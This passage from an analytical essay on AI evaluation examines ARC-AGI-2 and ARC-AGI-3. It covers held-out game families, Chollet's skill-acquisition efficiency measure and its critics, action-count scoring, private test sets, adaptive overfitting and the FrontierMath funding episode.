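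*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) made the puzzles harder but kept the format. The designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. This lowered the scores of narrow systems. Cognizant's model fell to about 17%, and Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reached 13.33% on the public evaluation set with a search program that contains no neural network. Case and Danger present their result as evidence that such programs can reason about new problems. A version of their program also recovered known differential equations from noisy data, so the approach isn't limited to puzzles. But in both cases, methods suited to the old format still earned points on the new puzzles, and the best large models could prepare by generating and solving similar puzzles.

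*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test generalization must draw private items from a different distribution than anything they publish, because harder items of the same kind are not enough.

### Private games unlike the public ones

In ARC-AGI-3, 110 of the 135 games are private, half for testing commercial models and half for the foundation's contest. The public games are easier and lack many of the rules of play that appear in the private ones. In one public game, the player moves around a map and transforms a symbol until it matches another. In a second, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights. Mastering both teaches a developer the format but should reveal little about what a private game will require.

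The foundation set up a small game studio to make the games. Its designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games and used no words, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They gave each game several mechanics, which later levels combine. The player receives no instructions and must work out the goal as well as the rules. The games' names are secret because they could hint at what to do, so the public knows each game only by a four-character code.

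To check that the games were still a fair test for people, the foundation had ten members of the public try each one and kept it only if at least two completed every level the first time they played. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

### The novelty test

The designers also needed a way to tell whether a game was new or just an old one in disguise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test based on the length of programs. Let P_A be a program that solves game A, P_B one that solves game B, and P_AB a single program that solves both. Writing |P| for the length of a program, the games are probably too alike if

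|P_AB| ≤ ½ (|P_A| + |P_B|)

The games fail if one program solves both and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions joined together.

Suppose that in game A the player pushes blocks onto squares of the same colour, and that game B has the same rules but different colours and maps. A solver for either game takes 120 lines of code. If the solver for A reads the colours from the screen, it also solves B without any change. One 120-line program then replaces two that total 240 lines, a saving of 50%, so the designers should reject one of the games.

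In game C, the player pours liquid between containers until it reaches marked heights. Its solver also has 120 lines, including the same 80 for reading the grid and searching. A program for both A and C needs those 80 lines once and two sets of 40 for the rules, 160 in all. That is only 33% shorter than the two separate solvers, which total 240 lines, so A and C count as distinct.

The threshold is more lenient than it may seem. If the solver for A needed ten extra lines to handle B's colours, the joint program would have 130 lines and save 46%. B would then pass as a new game, although it is only A with different colours. If P_A and P_B are the shortest possible solutions, P_AB must be at least as long as the longer of them, because it also solves each game. It is therefore at least as long as their average, and a pair can fail only if all three programs have the same length.

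Real programmers seldom find the shortest solution, so the test can catch other pairs, such as two long solvers full of special cases that one short general program could replace. The result also depends on whether the programmer notices what the games have in common. A failed test is good evidence that two games are too alike, but a pass is weak evidence that they differ. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't report how many pairs failed.

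Comparing games two at a time can also miss what a large group shares. If 50 games like A and C each have 40 lines of their own rules and share another 80 lines, every pair passes, with a saving of 33%. But a program for all 50 needs 80 + 50 × 40 = 2,080 lines instead of 6,000, a saving of 65%. A better measure for a milestone would be how much code a developer with solvers for all the public games still has to write for a private one. In this example it is 40 lines, a third of what someone starting from scratch would need.

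### How far preparation carries over

The foundation's experiment with harnesses directly tested whether preparing for a few games helps with others. The three target games were ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University let the model write and run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, because storing every screen would soon have exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

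This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0.0% on BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* lists neither game as a target, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls the TR87 variant a known environment, which would make the result a simple contrast between performance with and without preparation.

When transfer is this uneven, a milestone based on one hidden family can be misleading. An organizer who had picked TR87 would have concluded that the system generalized almost perfectly, while one who had picked BP35 would have concluded that it could do nothing. Adding fifty new levels of BP35 would not have fixed this, since they would all belong to the same game. A held-out test needs many families, and the organizer should report the score on each, because an average of 50% could mean moderate success on all of them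 or complete success on half.

Other results also suggest that harnesses carry over in part. The AI company Symbolica (2026) reported 36.08% on the 25 public games with a harness around Opus 4.6, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for models without one. It completed seven games, at least four of which were not among the three preview games Symbolica had already tried its harness on. Symbolica announced the score on the day the full set came out, so it had little time to tailor the harness to the new games unless it had seen more of them in advance. However, the score is unverified, and neither this result nor the Duke experiment involved the private games, which the foundation deliberately made different.

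A preview contest in the summer of 2025 did use three hidden games, but it exposed another weakness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) names StochasticGoose, a program from Tufa Labs, as the winner with a score of 12.58%. A small neural network learned during play which actions changed the picture, and the program favoured those actions. It used 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. Hiding the games does little against a program like this, because it needs no advance knowledge of them and little understanding of them while it plays.

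ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too open to random search. For the full release, the developers required that a million random steps should never beat any level after the introductory one, and the scoring heavily penalizes wasted moves. Tufa Labs has since changed its approach. Its entry, one of the winners at the first milestone of the 2026 contest, has a language model write code as it plays, though ARC Prize describes it as a spiritual successor to StochasticGoose. The team says that its gains came from better base models and that hand-crafted tools hurt performance. This is one team's explanation of its own result, but if it is right, the new games reward general improvement more than tailoring, as their designers intended.

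### Where a family ends

No agreed rule defines where one task family ends and the next begins. The private ARC-AGI-3 games have different mechanics from the public ones, but every game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes turns with the same small set of controls. All of them draw on the same basic concepts, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and agents that pursue goals. A developer can learn all this from the published description, write a program that generates similar games and train a system on thousands of them. The private games are then only partly new to that system. Someone who regards "turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid" as one family would say that the foundation has held out only individual games, not a family.

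This disagreement is partly about words, but an organizer can settle some of it with the kind of trial suggested earlier for choosing a bar. The organizer would train a weak open model on the public games and lookalikes, then measure how much it improves on the private ones. A large improvement would mean that the two sets are one family for the purposes of targeting, however different they seem to their designers. If the model hardly improves, the boundary is effective against at least that much effort. The experiments with harnesses are a start, but the foundation would have to run them on private games to test the boundary it drew.

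### New only once

A task family stops being new when developers learn what it contains, and they learn a lot from the first test. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% about five months later on the set reserved for commercial models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features.

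The particular games were still secret, but the preview had shown the format more than a year earlier, and the 25 public games had been available since March. Astra may have become much better at exploring unfamiliar problems, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games, or both. ARC Prize regards Astra as a marked step forward, though not as AGI. It found that the model recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, which is evidence that Astra was working out rules during play. The notes don't show how much of that ability came from practice on similar games, and ARC Prize doesn't discuss the model's training in its post.

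The launch scores in March were cleaner evidence in this respect, because developers had finished those models before most of the games became public. An organizer can build this into a milestone by testing only models completed before the new task family appeared, so that no company could have targeted it. The organizer then needs another family to test the next model.

Held-out task families are slow to make. ARC Prize's designers found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. They tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, over 2,893 attempts, and kept 135. At the roughly $13 per attempt that ARC Prize gives for participants' basic pay, the testers cost about $37,000, which is little compared with the $2 million in prizes on offer in 2026. It is harder to find people who can keep inventing games that differ from earlier ones without baffling ordinary players.

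ARC Prize plans replacements. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop, mentions annual releases up to a fifth version. By early October 2026, the foundation had not published a fourth. Its September post on Astra says only that it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, and Case and Danger likewise note that ARC-AGI-4 has no official release material. Someone setting a milestone for 2030 therefore can't name the family in advance, and wouldn't want to, because that would let developers prepare. The milestone's terms can specify only who will create the family and under what constraints.

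### Novel or merely odd

The less a task resembles anything in a model's training, the more likely it is that a failure is due to unfamiliarity rather than a lack of ability. For example, ARC-AGI-3 presents grids of coloured cells to models that have learned mostly from text, so critics can reasonably ask whether low scores reflect poor reasoning or an unfamiliar interface.

The TR87 result partly answers this, because Opus 4.6 succeeded there through the same interface once it had a suitable harness. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models often recognized what a single action did but failed to combine such observations to work out how the whole game worked. They also repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Sokoban. For example,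 GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, treated a central object as the ball and wasted its moves as a result.

These errors look like real failures to adapt, which a test of novelty should catch. But the designers deliberately made games for which knowledge of older games is a poor guide. In most work, prior knowledge is a good guide, because a new tax form resembles last year's and a new programming language has much in common with existing ones. *ARC-AGI-3* itself says that reasoning models had already proved very useful as coding tools when the best of them scored 0.5% on its games, so the low scores did not mean that these systems could do little of value.

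In the first section's invented example, systems with the ability passed 90% of the time and those without it 3%, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the ability. Suppose a very odd test lowers these rates to 30% and 1%. A pass still has a ratio of 30, but a failure is now much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. An observer who initially thought the ability 50% likely would drop to about 9% after a failure on the first test, but only to about 41% after a failure on the odd one. Organizers can therefore use odd task families to confirm an ability, but should give little weight to failures on them.

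A held-out family also has to test the ability that the milestone stands for. If the claim is that a system can take over unfamiliar office work, a secret kind of office task is a better test than a secret kind of grid game, even though it will overlap more with the training data. Abstract games suit a claim about learning from scratch, which is what the ARC Prize Foundation wants to test.

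## Chollet's criterion: efficiency at acquiring new skills

A held-out task family is meant to stop developers from preparing for a test. In 2019 Chollet proposed to allow preparation and measure how much of it a system needed. If two systems performed equally well, one that had learned from little prior knowledge and little practice would score higher than one whose developers had supplied most of the solution. He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency and defines it mathematically. Nobody can compute it, so ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead. Counting moves works well against some kinds of task-specific engineering, but it can rank two systems in the opposite order from his definition.

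### Learners and the programs they produce

Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that learns and skill to the program it produces. In his terms, an intelligent system generates skill programs, each of which performs one task. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one of those games is a skill program.

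A task presents situations, such as chess positions, and scores the responses. During training, the system produces a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the task returns a score and feedback. The system uses the feedback to update itself, then produces a new program for the next situation. This sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. After training, the last skill program responds to a separate series of situations, and the system can no longer change the program. The program's skill is its average total score over all possible series of this kind. The program solves the task if its skill reaches a chosen threshold θ.

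This last phase differs from a school exam, where a person can still learn from the questions. Chollet therefore treats a test in which the test-taker adapts along the way as part of training. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it is still in the training phase.

### Prior knowledge and practice in a common unit

To compare prior knowledge with practice, Chollet measures both by the length of programs. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs s. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can be much shorter than a list of the results. Relative complexity, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program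 that outputs s₁ when given s₂ as input. If s₂ already contains most of s₁, that program can be short.

Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation phase, and TrainSol the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

This is the share of the solution that is still missing when the training solution is available. It is zero if the shortest program that fits the training situations also passes the evaluation, and close to 1 if that program is no help. (The sentence that introduces the formula describes the ratio the other way round, as the share that the training solution explains, but the rest of the discussion agrees with the formula.)

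Chollet uses points on a line to illustrate that the shortest program for past situations discards any information it didn't need, some of which may be useful later. The point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is that every point above zero is true. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly.

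So far the formula covers only system-centric generalization. For the developer-aware kind, Chollet also makes the initial system, IS₀, available for free:

GD_IS = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Anything developers built into the system now counts as already known. If an engineer has written the entire solution into it, the difficulty falls to zero.

The system's priors are the share of the solution that it contains before training:

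P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

Knowledge counts as a prior only if it is relevant to the task. A system that contains an encyclopaedia has hardly any priors about a grid game if the encyclopaedia doesn't help it play.

Experience is the relevant information that the system could have gained from its practice. If IS_t is the system at step t and data_t is what it receives at that step,

E = Σ_t [H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / H(Sol)

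A repeated example adds to a system's experience only if the system didn't absorb it the first time, so a slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same material.

### The combined measure, with an example

The intelligence of a system over a set of tasks, which Chollet calls its scope, is

I = Avg_T { ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD_IS / (P + E) }

For each task T, the sum runs over the curricula C that bring the system up to the threshold, each weighted by its probability p_C. A system that learns a task only some of the time therefore gets a lower score. The weight ω_T reflects how much we value the task and puts scores from different tasks on a common scale. The choice of scope and weights is subjective, and Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale of intelligence.

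Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and the weights and probabilities are 1. A newcomer starts with 100 relevant bits and gets the other 900 from one pass through the training examples, so P = 0.1 and E = 0.9. A specialist, trained earlier on similar tasks, starts with 800 bits and needs 200 more, so P = 0.8 and E = 0.2. Both end with equally good programs. For the newcomer, the training solution and the initial system together lack 600 bits of the solution, so the developer-aware difficulty is 0.6. For the specialist, they lack 120 bits because the initial system already contained most of the rest, so the difficulty is 0.12.

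The newcomer's score is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6 and the specialist's is 0.12/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.12. At equal skill, the specialist gets a fifth of the newcomer's score. P + E is 1 for both, so the specialist's lower score comes entirely from the lower difficulty.

A slow learner that starts where the newcomer did but learns only 300 bits in each pass needs three passes. It could have learned 900 bits from the first, 600 from the second and 300 from the third, so E = 1.8 and its score is 0.6/1.9, or about 0.32. A program with the whole solution built in scores zero, no matter how well it plays.

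### Why nobody can compute it

No general method can find a string's complexity, H. The length of any program that prints the string is an upper limit, but we can't in general tell whether a shorter program exists. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, notes that no computable function can even approximate H to within a fixed distance for all strings.

The formula would be hard to use even with a good approximation of H. It requires the shortest solution to each task, which nobody knows for a game like Dota 2, and the probability of every possible curriculum. It also requires the complete initial system, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

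Gurevich, a logician, also argues that the formalization is unsound. Generalization difficulty is a ratio of two complexities, and complexity depends on the programming language. Chollet treats this dependence as harmless because switching between universal languages changes H by at most a constant, but adding a constant to both parts of a ratio changes the ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task's difficulty is 1/100 in one language and 1,000,001/1,000,100 in another, where every complexity is a million bits greater. The change of language alone moves the task from almost no generalization difficulty to nearly the maximum of 1.

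This is correct, but the example needs a constant ten thousand times larger than the solution. If the solution has a complexity of ten million bits and switching languages changes each complexity by at most 100,000 bits, the ratio can change by only about two percentage points. Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a single language carefully and keep to it. He thinks the approach doesn't really rest on algorithmic information theory, which serves better as inspiration. The informal idea still holds despite his criticism, but anyone who wants a number needs another way to calculate it.

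### Core knowledge

Chollet recognizes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar prior knowledge. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience. A test that compares systems with people should assume only what people know at birth.

Chollet takes his list of that knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology with four parts. People expect objects to hold together, to keep existing and to affect one another only by contact. They expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals efficiently. They have a sense of small numbers, which they can compare, add and subtract. They grasp basic geometry, such as distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another. A test built on these priors must avoid language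 and learned symbols, even arrows. The ARC-AGI-3 designers worked under similar restrictions.

These restrictions control what a test requires, but not what a system already knows. In 2019 Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Taken literally, that excludes every large language model. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts in the formula, so one could defend testing a model if most of what it has learned is irrelevant to abstract puzzles. That defence doesn't apply to a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, because that knowledge is relevant.

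Human testers also bring prior knowledge to the comparison. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 were adults, many of whom have played video games and know that games come in levels, that early levels teach the controls, and that a shrinking bar is probably a bad sign. Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't settled exactly which knowledge is innate.

### Counting moves

The first ARC benchmark marked each puzzle right or wrong. In his own list of its weaknesses, Chollet suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and receive feedback until it could solve them reliably, and scoring it on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar approach, in which the player learns a little more about the rules of an unfamiliar game with each move, so the number of moves needed to complete a level is a rough measure of experience.

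*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model are free. Let a be the number of actions the system took on a level and h the human baseline. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level on their first attempt at the game, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of testers did so. Each level's weight is its number, because the first level is a tutorial that a system might complete by chance. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

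If people need 10 actions for a level and a system takes 100, the level score is (10/100)² = 1%. But the official leaderboard stops a run once it reaches five times the human number of actions, so the lowest official score for a completed level is (1/5)² = 4%. The foundation considers the effect of this limit negligible. It is negligible for the level itself, but a system stopped on level 2 also loses any chance to do well on level 3.

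A system that completes every level in twice the human number of actions scores 25%. Without the squaring it would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. If a system matches people on the first three levels of five and then gets stuck, its score is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Playing those three levels faster than people wouldn't raise it further. (*ARC-AGI-3* uses five levels in its formula, although its design rules require at least six. With six, the same performance would earn 6/21, or about 29%.)

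The cap on level scores limits the effect of lucky shortcuts. If people need 20 actions and a system finds a trick that takes 2, its uncapped score for that level would be 10,000%. But the published descriptions of the cap are inconsistent. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a maximum level score of 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132.25%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a score cap raised from 100% to 115%. The changelog in ARC Prize's documentation fits the formula better, because it describes a change from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline.

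The difference can be large within a single game. Suppose a system reaches the cap on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions as a human on the fifth. It scores 96.5% under the formula, but 85% if 115% is the true maximum. Whether it passes a 90% milestone would depend on which version the organizer's code uses.

The baseline, which at launch was the second-best of ten players, has also changed. In an online discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, critics objected that this compared AI with unusually good players instead of average ones. The foundation later switched to the median player so that one exceptionally efficient run would no longer set the standard. According to ARC Prize, the new baseline and the higher cap together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. A better system would gain much more from them. For example, if the second-best player takes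 20 actions and the median player takes 30, the score of a system that takes 30 would rise from 44% to 100%.

### Does efficiency bar engineering?

The argument for the criterion is that developers can give a system skill without general ability only by supplying knowledge or practice. An efficiency score falls as either increases, so task-specific engineering can't produce a high score, and a system that scores high must be good at learning.

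However, developers can also supply computing power. Once a system has a rough idea of a game's rules, it can simulate thousands of move sequences before making a move. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as separate quantities that a definition could include. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that counting actions accounts for such resources. That is reasonable for risk, since each action could lose the game, but not for computation, because reasoning doesn't count as an action. Astra's best run cost $18,817 by ARC Prize's figures, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 in basic pay for a human attempt. Heavy computation makes the comparison with people less fair, but a search method that works on any game is not task-specific engineering.

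The score does penalize practice during the test. StochasticGoose, the winner of the preview contest, used an average of more than 14,000 actions for each level it completed. If people needed 50 actions for a level, the official limit would now stop such a program after 250. This improves on a test that only measures whether the system eventually wins.

The score's main weakness is that it counts only the experience a system gains during the test, and ignores pretraining and practice on similar games. Suppose the newcomer and the specialist play a game in which each action reveals 10 bits of the information the player lacks, and the human baseline is 60 actions. The newcomer needs 900 bits, so it takes 90 actions and scores (60/90)² = 44%. The specialist needs 200 bits, so it takes 20 actions and reaches the cap. The specialist would score far higher than the newcomer on ARC-AGI-3, although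 its score on the formal measure is only a fifth of the newcomer's.

The formal measure avoids this because it includes everything the system has received. Pretraining counts whether we class it as prior knowledge or as experience, since both are in the denominator. Counting moves leaves out one of these two terms and relies on the design of the test to keep it equal for everyone. Action efficiency is therefore informative only if the task family is held out. If a developer can prepare for the family, the preparation is measured as efficiency.

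The foundation took more care to rule out prior exposure in people than in models. In its report on the preview, ARC Prize says it counts only a person's first run at a game, to measure learning and not memorization. It couldn't be sure that online players' recorded first runs were their first, because some might have played anonymously before logging in. So it relied on supervised tests for the full release. The private games give some of the same protection against models having played them before. But a model can be new to a game and still have played a million similar ones, more than any human tester has had time to play.

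Results on the earlier puzzles show how much a score can depend on practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A program called CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, reached between 20% and 34% on the easier ARC-AGI-1 by training on each puzzle as it was presented. These are different benchmarks, and a small number of parameters doesn't guarantee that the designers supplied little knowledge. But CompressARC could well rank above the contest winners on Chollet's formula, and a leaderboard of scores can't show that.

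Chollet also suggested a test that accounts for earlier practice. Developers train a system on some game X, and an arbiter secretly creates variants that play differently. The score is the amount of experience the system needs to reach a set level of skill on each variant, adjusted for how far the variant departs from X. A system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends or, in a weaker version of the test, new Dota 2 characters. This would make a good milestone because it doesn't matter how heavily developers trained on X, but the arbiter must know that they trained only on X. The starting point is again unknown for a closed model that could have practised on every game in the genre.

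### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, where Astra scored far higher than on ARC Prize's standard harness. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could complete the games.

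The baseline that Astra beat is the median among people who completed the level. It excludes those who gave up, so it is a higher standard than the typical tester.

In another respect, the comparison favours Astra. Testers received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to play fast but no financial reason to save moves. A model can spend as long on each action as its budget allows. The Decoder cautioned at launch that the benchmark doesn't measure people and machines on the same scale. A fairer human baseline would come from people who were paid to use fewer actions and given time to think. Some testers replayed levels to improve their efficiency, but the published figures don't show how much better people could do if they all tried.

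Astra's efficiency rules out blind search. It also suggests that E was small, at least when measured in game moves. But we don't know P, so we can't tell whether Astra resembles the newcomer or the specialist.

If leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as well as people, action counts also add little to a record of which levels a model completed. The counts are still useful for excluding brute force, but they are less informative than the foundation had hoped for comparing leading models or detecting that one of them has prepared.

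ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", and it had already said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas ARC-AGI-3 covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals. Chollet's formula supports the same caution because it averages over a scope of tasks, and efficiency at short puzzle games is evidence only about such games.

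### Whether efficiency is the right thing to measure

Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, for his opinion of the definition. Valiant replied, "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" He doubts that any formal model can match the broad everyday idea of intelligence, and thinks that whoever proposes a model should say what important phenomenon it captures. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. He reports that others have asked whether the definition covers creativity.

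Chollet partly answered this in advance. His 2019 paper aims to give researchers a useful target and does not claim to offer the one true definition or seek a broad consensus. He quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a complete theory of intelligence, but it is less satisfactory for a milestone, which people use to predict what else a system can do.

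Chollet listed as a weakness of the first ARC that its validity had not been established, meaning that nobody had shown that its scores predicted performance at anything else. He still expected that a system with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess.

The prediction hasn't fared well so far. Vahdati and colleagues report that by early 2026 the best models scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-1, while an average crowd worker solves 77% of its public evaluation puzzles. Yet *ARC-AGI-3* maintains that such models can automate work only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback. Solving the puzzles may have required less general ability than Chollet expected, developers may have trained for them, or both. ARC-AGI-1 scored correct answers without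 accounting for how much earlier practice a system had used, so its failure as a predictor isn't direct evidence against efficiency as a criterion.

Efficiency is also only one of several things people mean by general intelligence. Aguilera Briones compares it with Google DeepMind's levels of performance and with a psychometric profile modelled on an educated adult, and concludes that these are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. Efficiency suits a milestone about whether AI could cope with unfamiliar work that nobody has trained it to do.

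A different approach tries to account for familiarity without measuring learning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales for how much they demand of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. The paper then estimates a model's abilities from the levels of demand it can handle. One scale, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is, because a model may answer a common type of question from memory.

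Across 15 language models, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods trained directly on the question text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The approach requires only a model's answers, so it also works for closed models. But atypicality describes how common a question is in general, and a question that is rare on the web can still be familiar to a model whose developer privately generated a million like it.

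## Private evaluation sets

Held-out games and counts of moves both lose their value if a developer can get the games in advance. An organizer therefore has to hide the test items from companies while testing their systems on them. The usual solution is a private evaluation set, a collection of items that the organizer doesn't publish. If the items stay secret, a model can't have memorized them and an engineer can't have programmed in the solutions. But developers can still practise the format, as the ARC-AGI-1 contests showed.

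*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how much a private test set protects a benchmark. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures, judges how far each countermeasure reduces the risk, and scores 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100. The longevity part of the score covers failures that develop over time, such as developers training on the test. The private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 52 for longevity and the public version 9. MMLU scored 11 and GSM8K 5. Only AILuminate, a safety benchmark that some of the same researchers helped to create, scored higher than private ARC-AGI-1, at 75.

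These scores measure an organizer's precautions, not how much a test has degraded. The researchers compared longevity with how long AI systems took to surpass people, which was longest for private ARC, but they had only seven benchmarks and drew no conclusion.

### Why a closed model makes a set semi-private

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its items into public, semi-private and private sets. It needs two hidden sets because it can't test closed models as securely as open-source programs. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, staff read the code of an outside team's open-source program to make sure that it doesn't record the items or contact unknown services, then swap in the hidden items and run it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so staff have to send it each item through the company's interface and can't see what else the company does with the item.

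The foundation therefore uses the semi-private set for commercial models and saves the fully private one for its contest. A small number of trusted partners also have access to the private set.

How much a company could learn from the traffic depends on the test. With a grid puzzle, it receives the question and its own model's answer, but not the official solution. With an ARC-AGI-3 game, it receives every screen and sends every move, so a record of a successful run amounts to a worked solution.

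The foundation has two main defences. It requires every provider to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, promising not to keep the test data, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so that attention moves to new items as the old ones become more exposed. It also turns off web search during tests, because a model that searched for a puzzle could send part of it to outside websites.

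ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because limited leakage is still possible. A retention agreement gives a company a legal and commercial reason to delete the items, but the foundation can't inspect the company's servers to confirm that it did. If the foundation finds that someone targeted the hidden items, it can remove the scores, announce the removal and ban the offender from future tests, but these penalties deter only companies that expect to get caught.

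The foundation also tests commercial models only if they come from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers push a company towards general ability and away from overfitting. The theory has some merit, because customers will leave if a model can only solve puzzles. But a company with high revenue can afford to serve its customers well and also train on a million puzzles.

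ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so only the latest replacement came after about a year. The first private set was used for several contests, over which it could have become a less reliable test in a way that no retention agreement prevents.

### How scores leak information

Every time an organizer reports a score, the developer learns something about the hidden items. Adaptive overfitting happens when developers use these scores to decide which changes to keep, and so fit a system to items they have never seen.

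Suppose a hidden set has 100 puzzles and a program has a 30% chance of solving any puzzle of this kind, so it scores 30 on average. Its developer then makes 100 variants that are equally good but solve different puzzles by chance. If their successes are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 42 on average. With 10,000 variants, the best will score about 48. On a fresh set of puzzles, the winner will go back to about 30, because it is no better than the original program.

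Real variants of one program tend to succeed on the same puzzles, so luck usually adds less than this. But a developer can also combine several lucky changes, which may add more. In the worst case, the scores reveal the answers. If a test has 100 true-or-false questions, a developer can answer "true" to all of them and then change one answer at a time. Each change raises or lowers the total by one, which reveals the answer to that question, so the developer can learn every answer in about a hundred submissions.

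McGregor and colleagues report that four years of competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations on the private ARC-AGI-1 set, and that the benchmark's creators suspected overfitting as a result. McGregor and colleagues' list already had an entry for benchmarks that developers can run an unlimited number of times, but it didn't fit a contest that limited each team and still added up to thousands of runs, so they proposed a new entry. Nobody has shown how many points the 10,000 evaluations added to scores. Some of the submissions came from teams with substantially different methods, and their scores would have risen anyway.

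An organizer can slow the leak by limiting submissions or rounding the scores. It is better to keep a second hidden set, show developers scores only on the first, and use the second once to decide the result. In the example above, the variant that scored 42 would then get about 30 on the second set, so the 42 would not be mistaken for progress.

ARC Prize tells providers of commercial models that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. It publishes an unreleased model's result no later than 30 days after the model's public release, but it sets no deadline for a model that is never released. If a company had three candidates scored and released only the best, it would gain a little from luck, and the public would see one score instead of three. Three tries matter much less than 10,000, but a milestone's terms could close this gap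 by requiring the organizer to publish every run.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

A developer who owns a private test can see it without a leak. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems. It kept nearly all of them unpublished, and at least one news article said this was to stop AI companies from training on them. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. At about the same time, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper.

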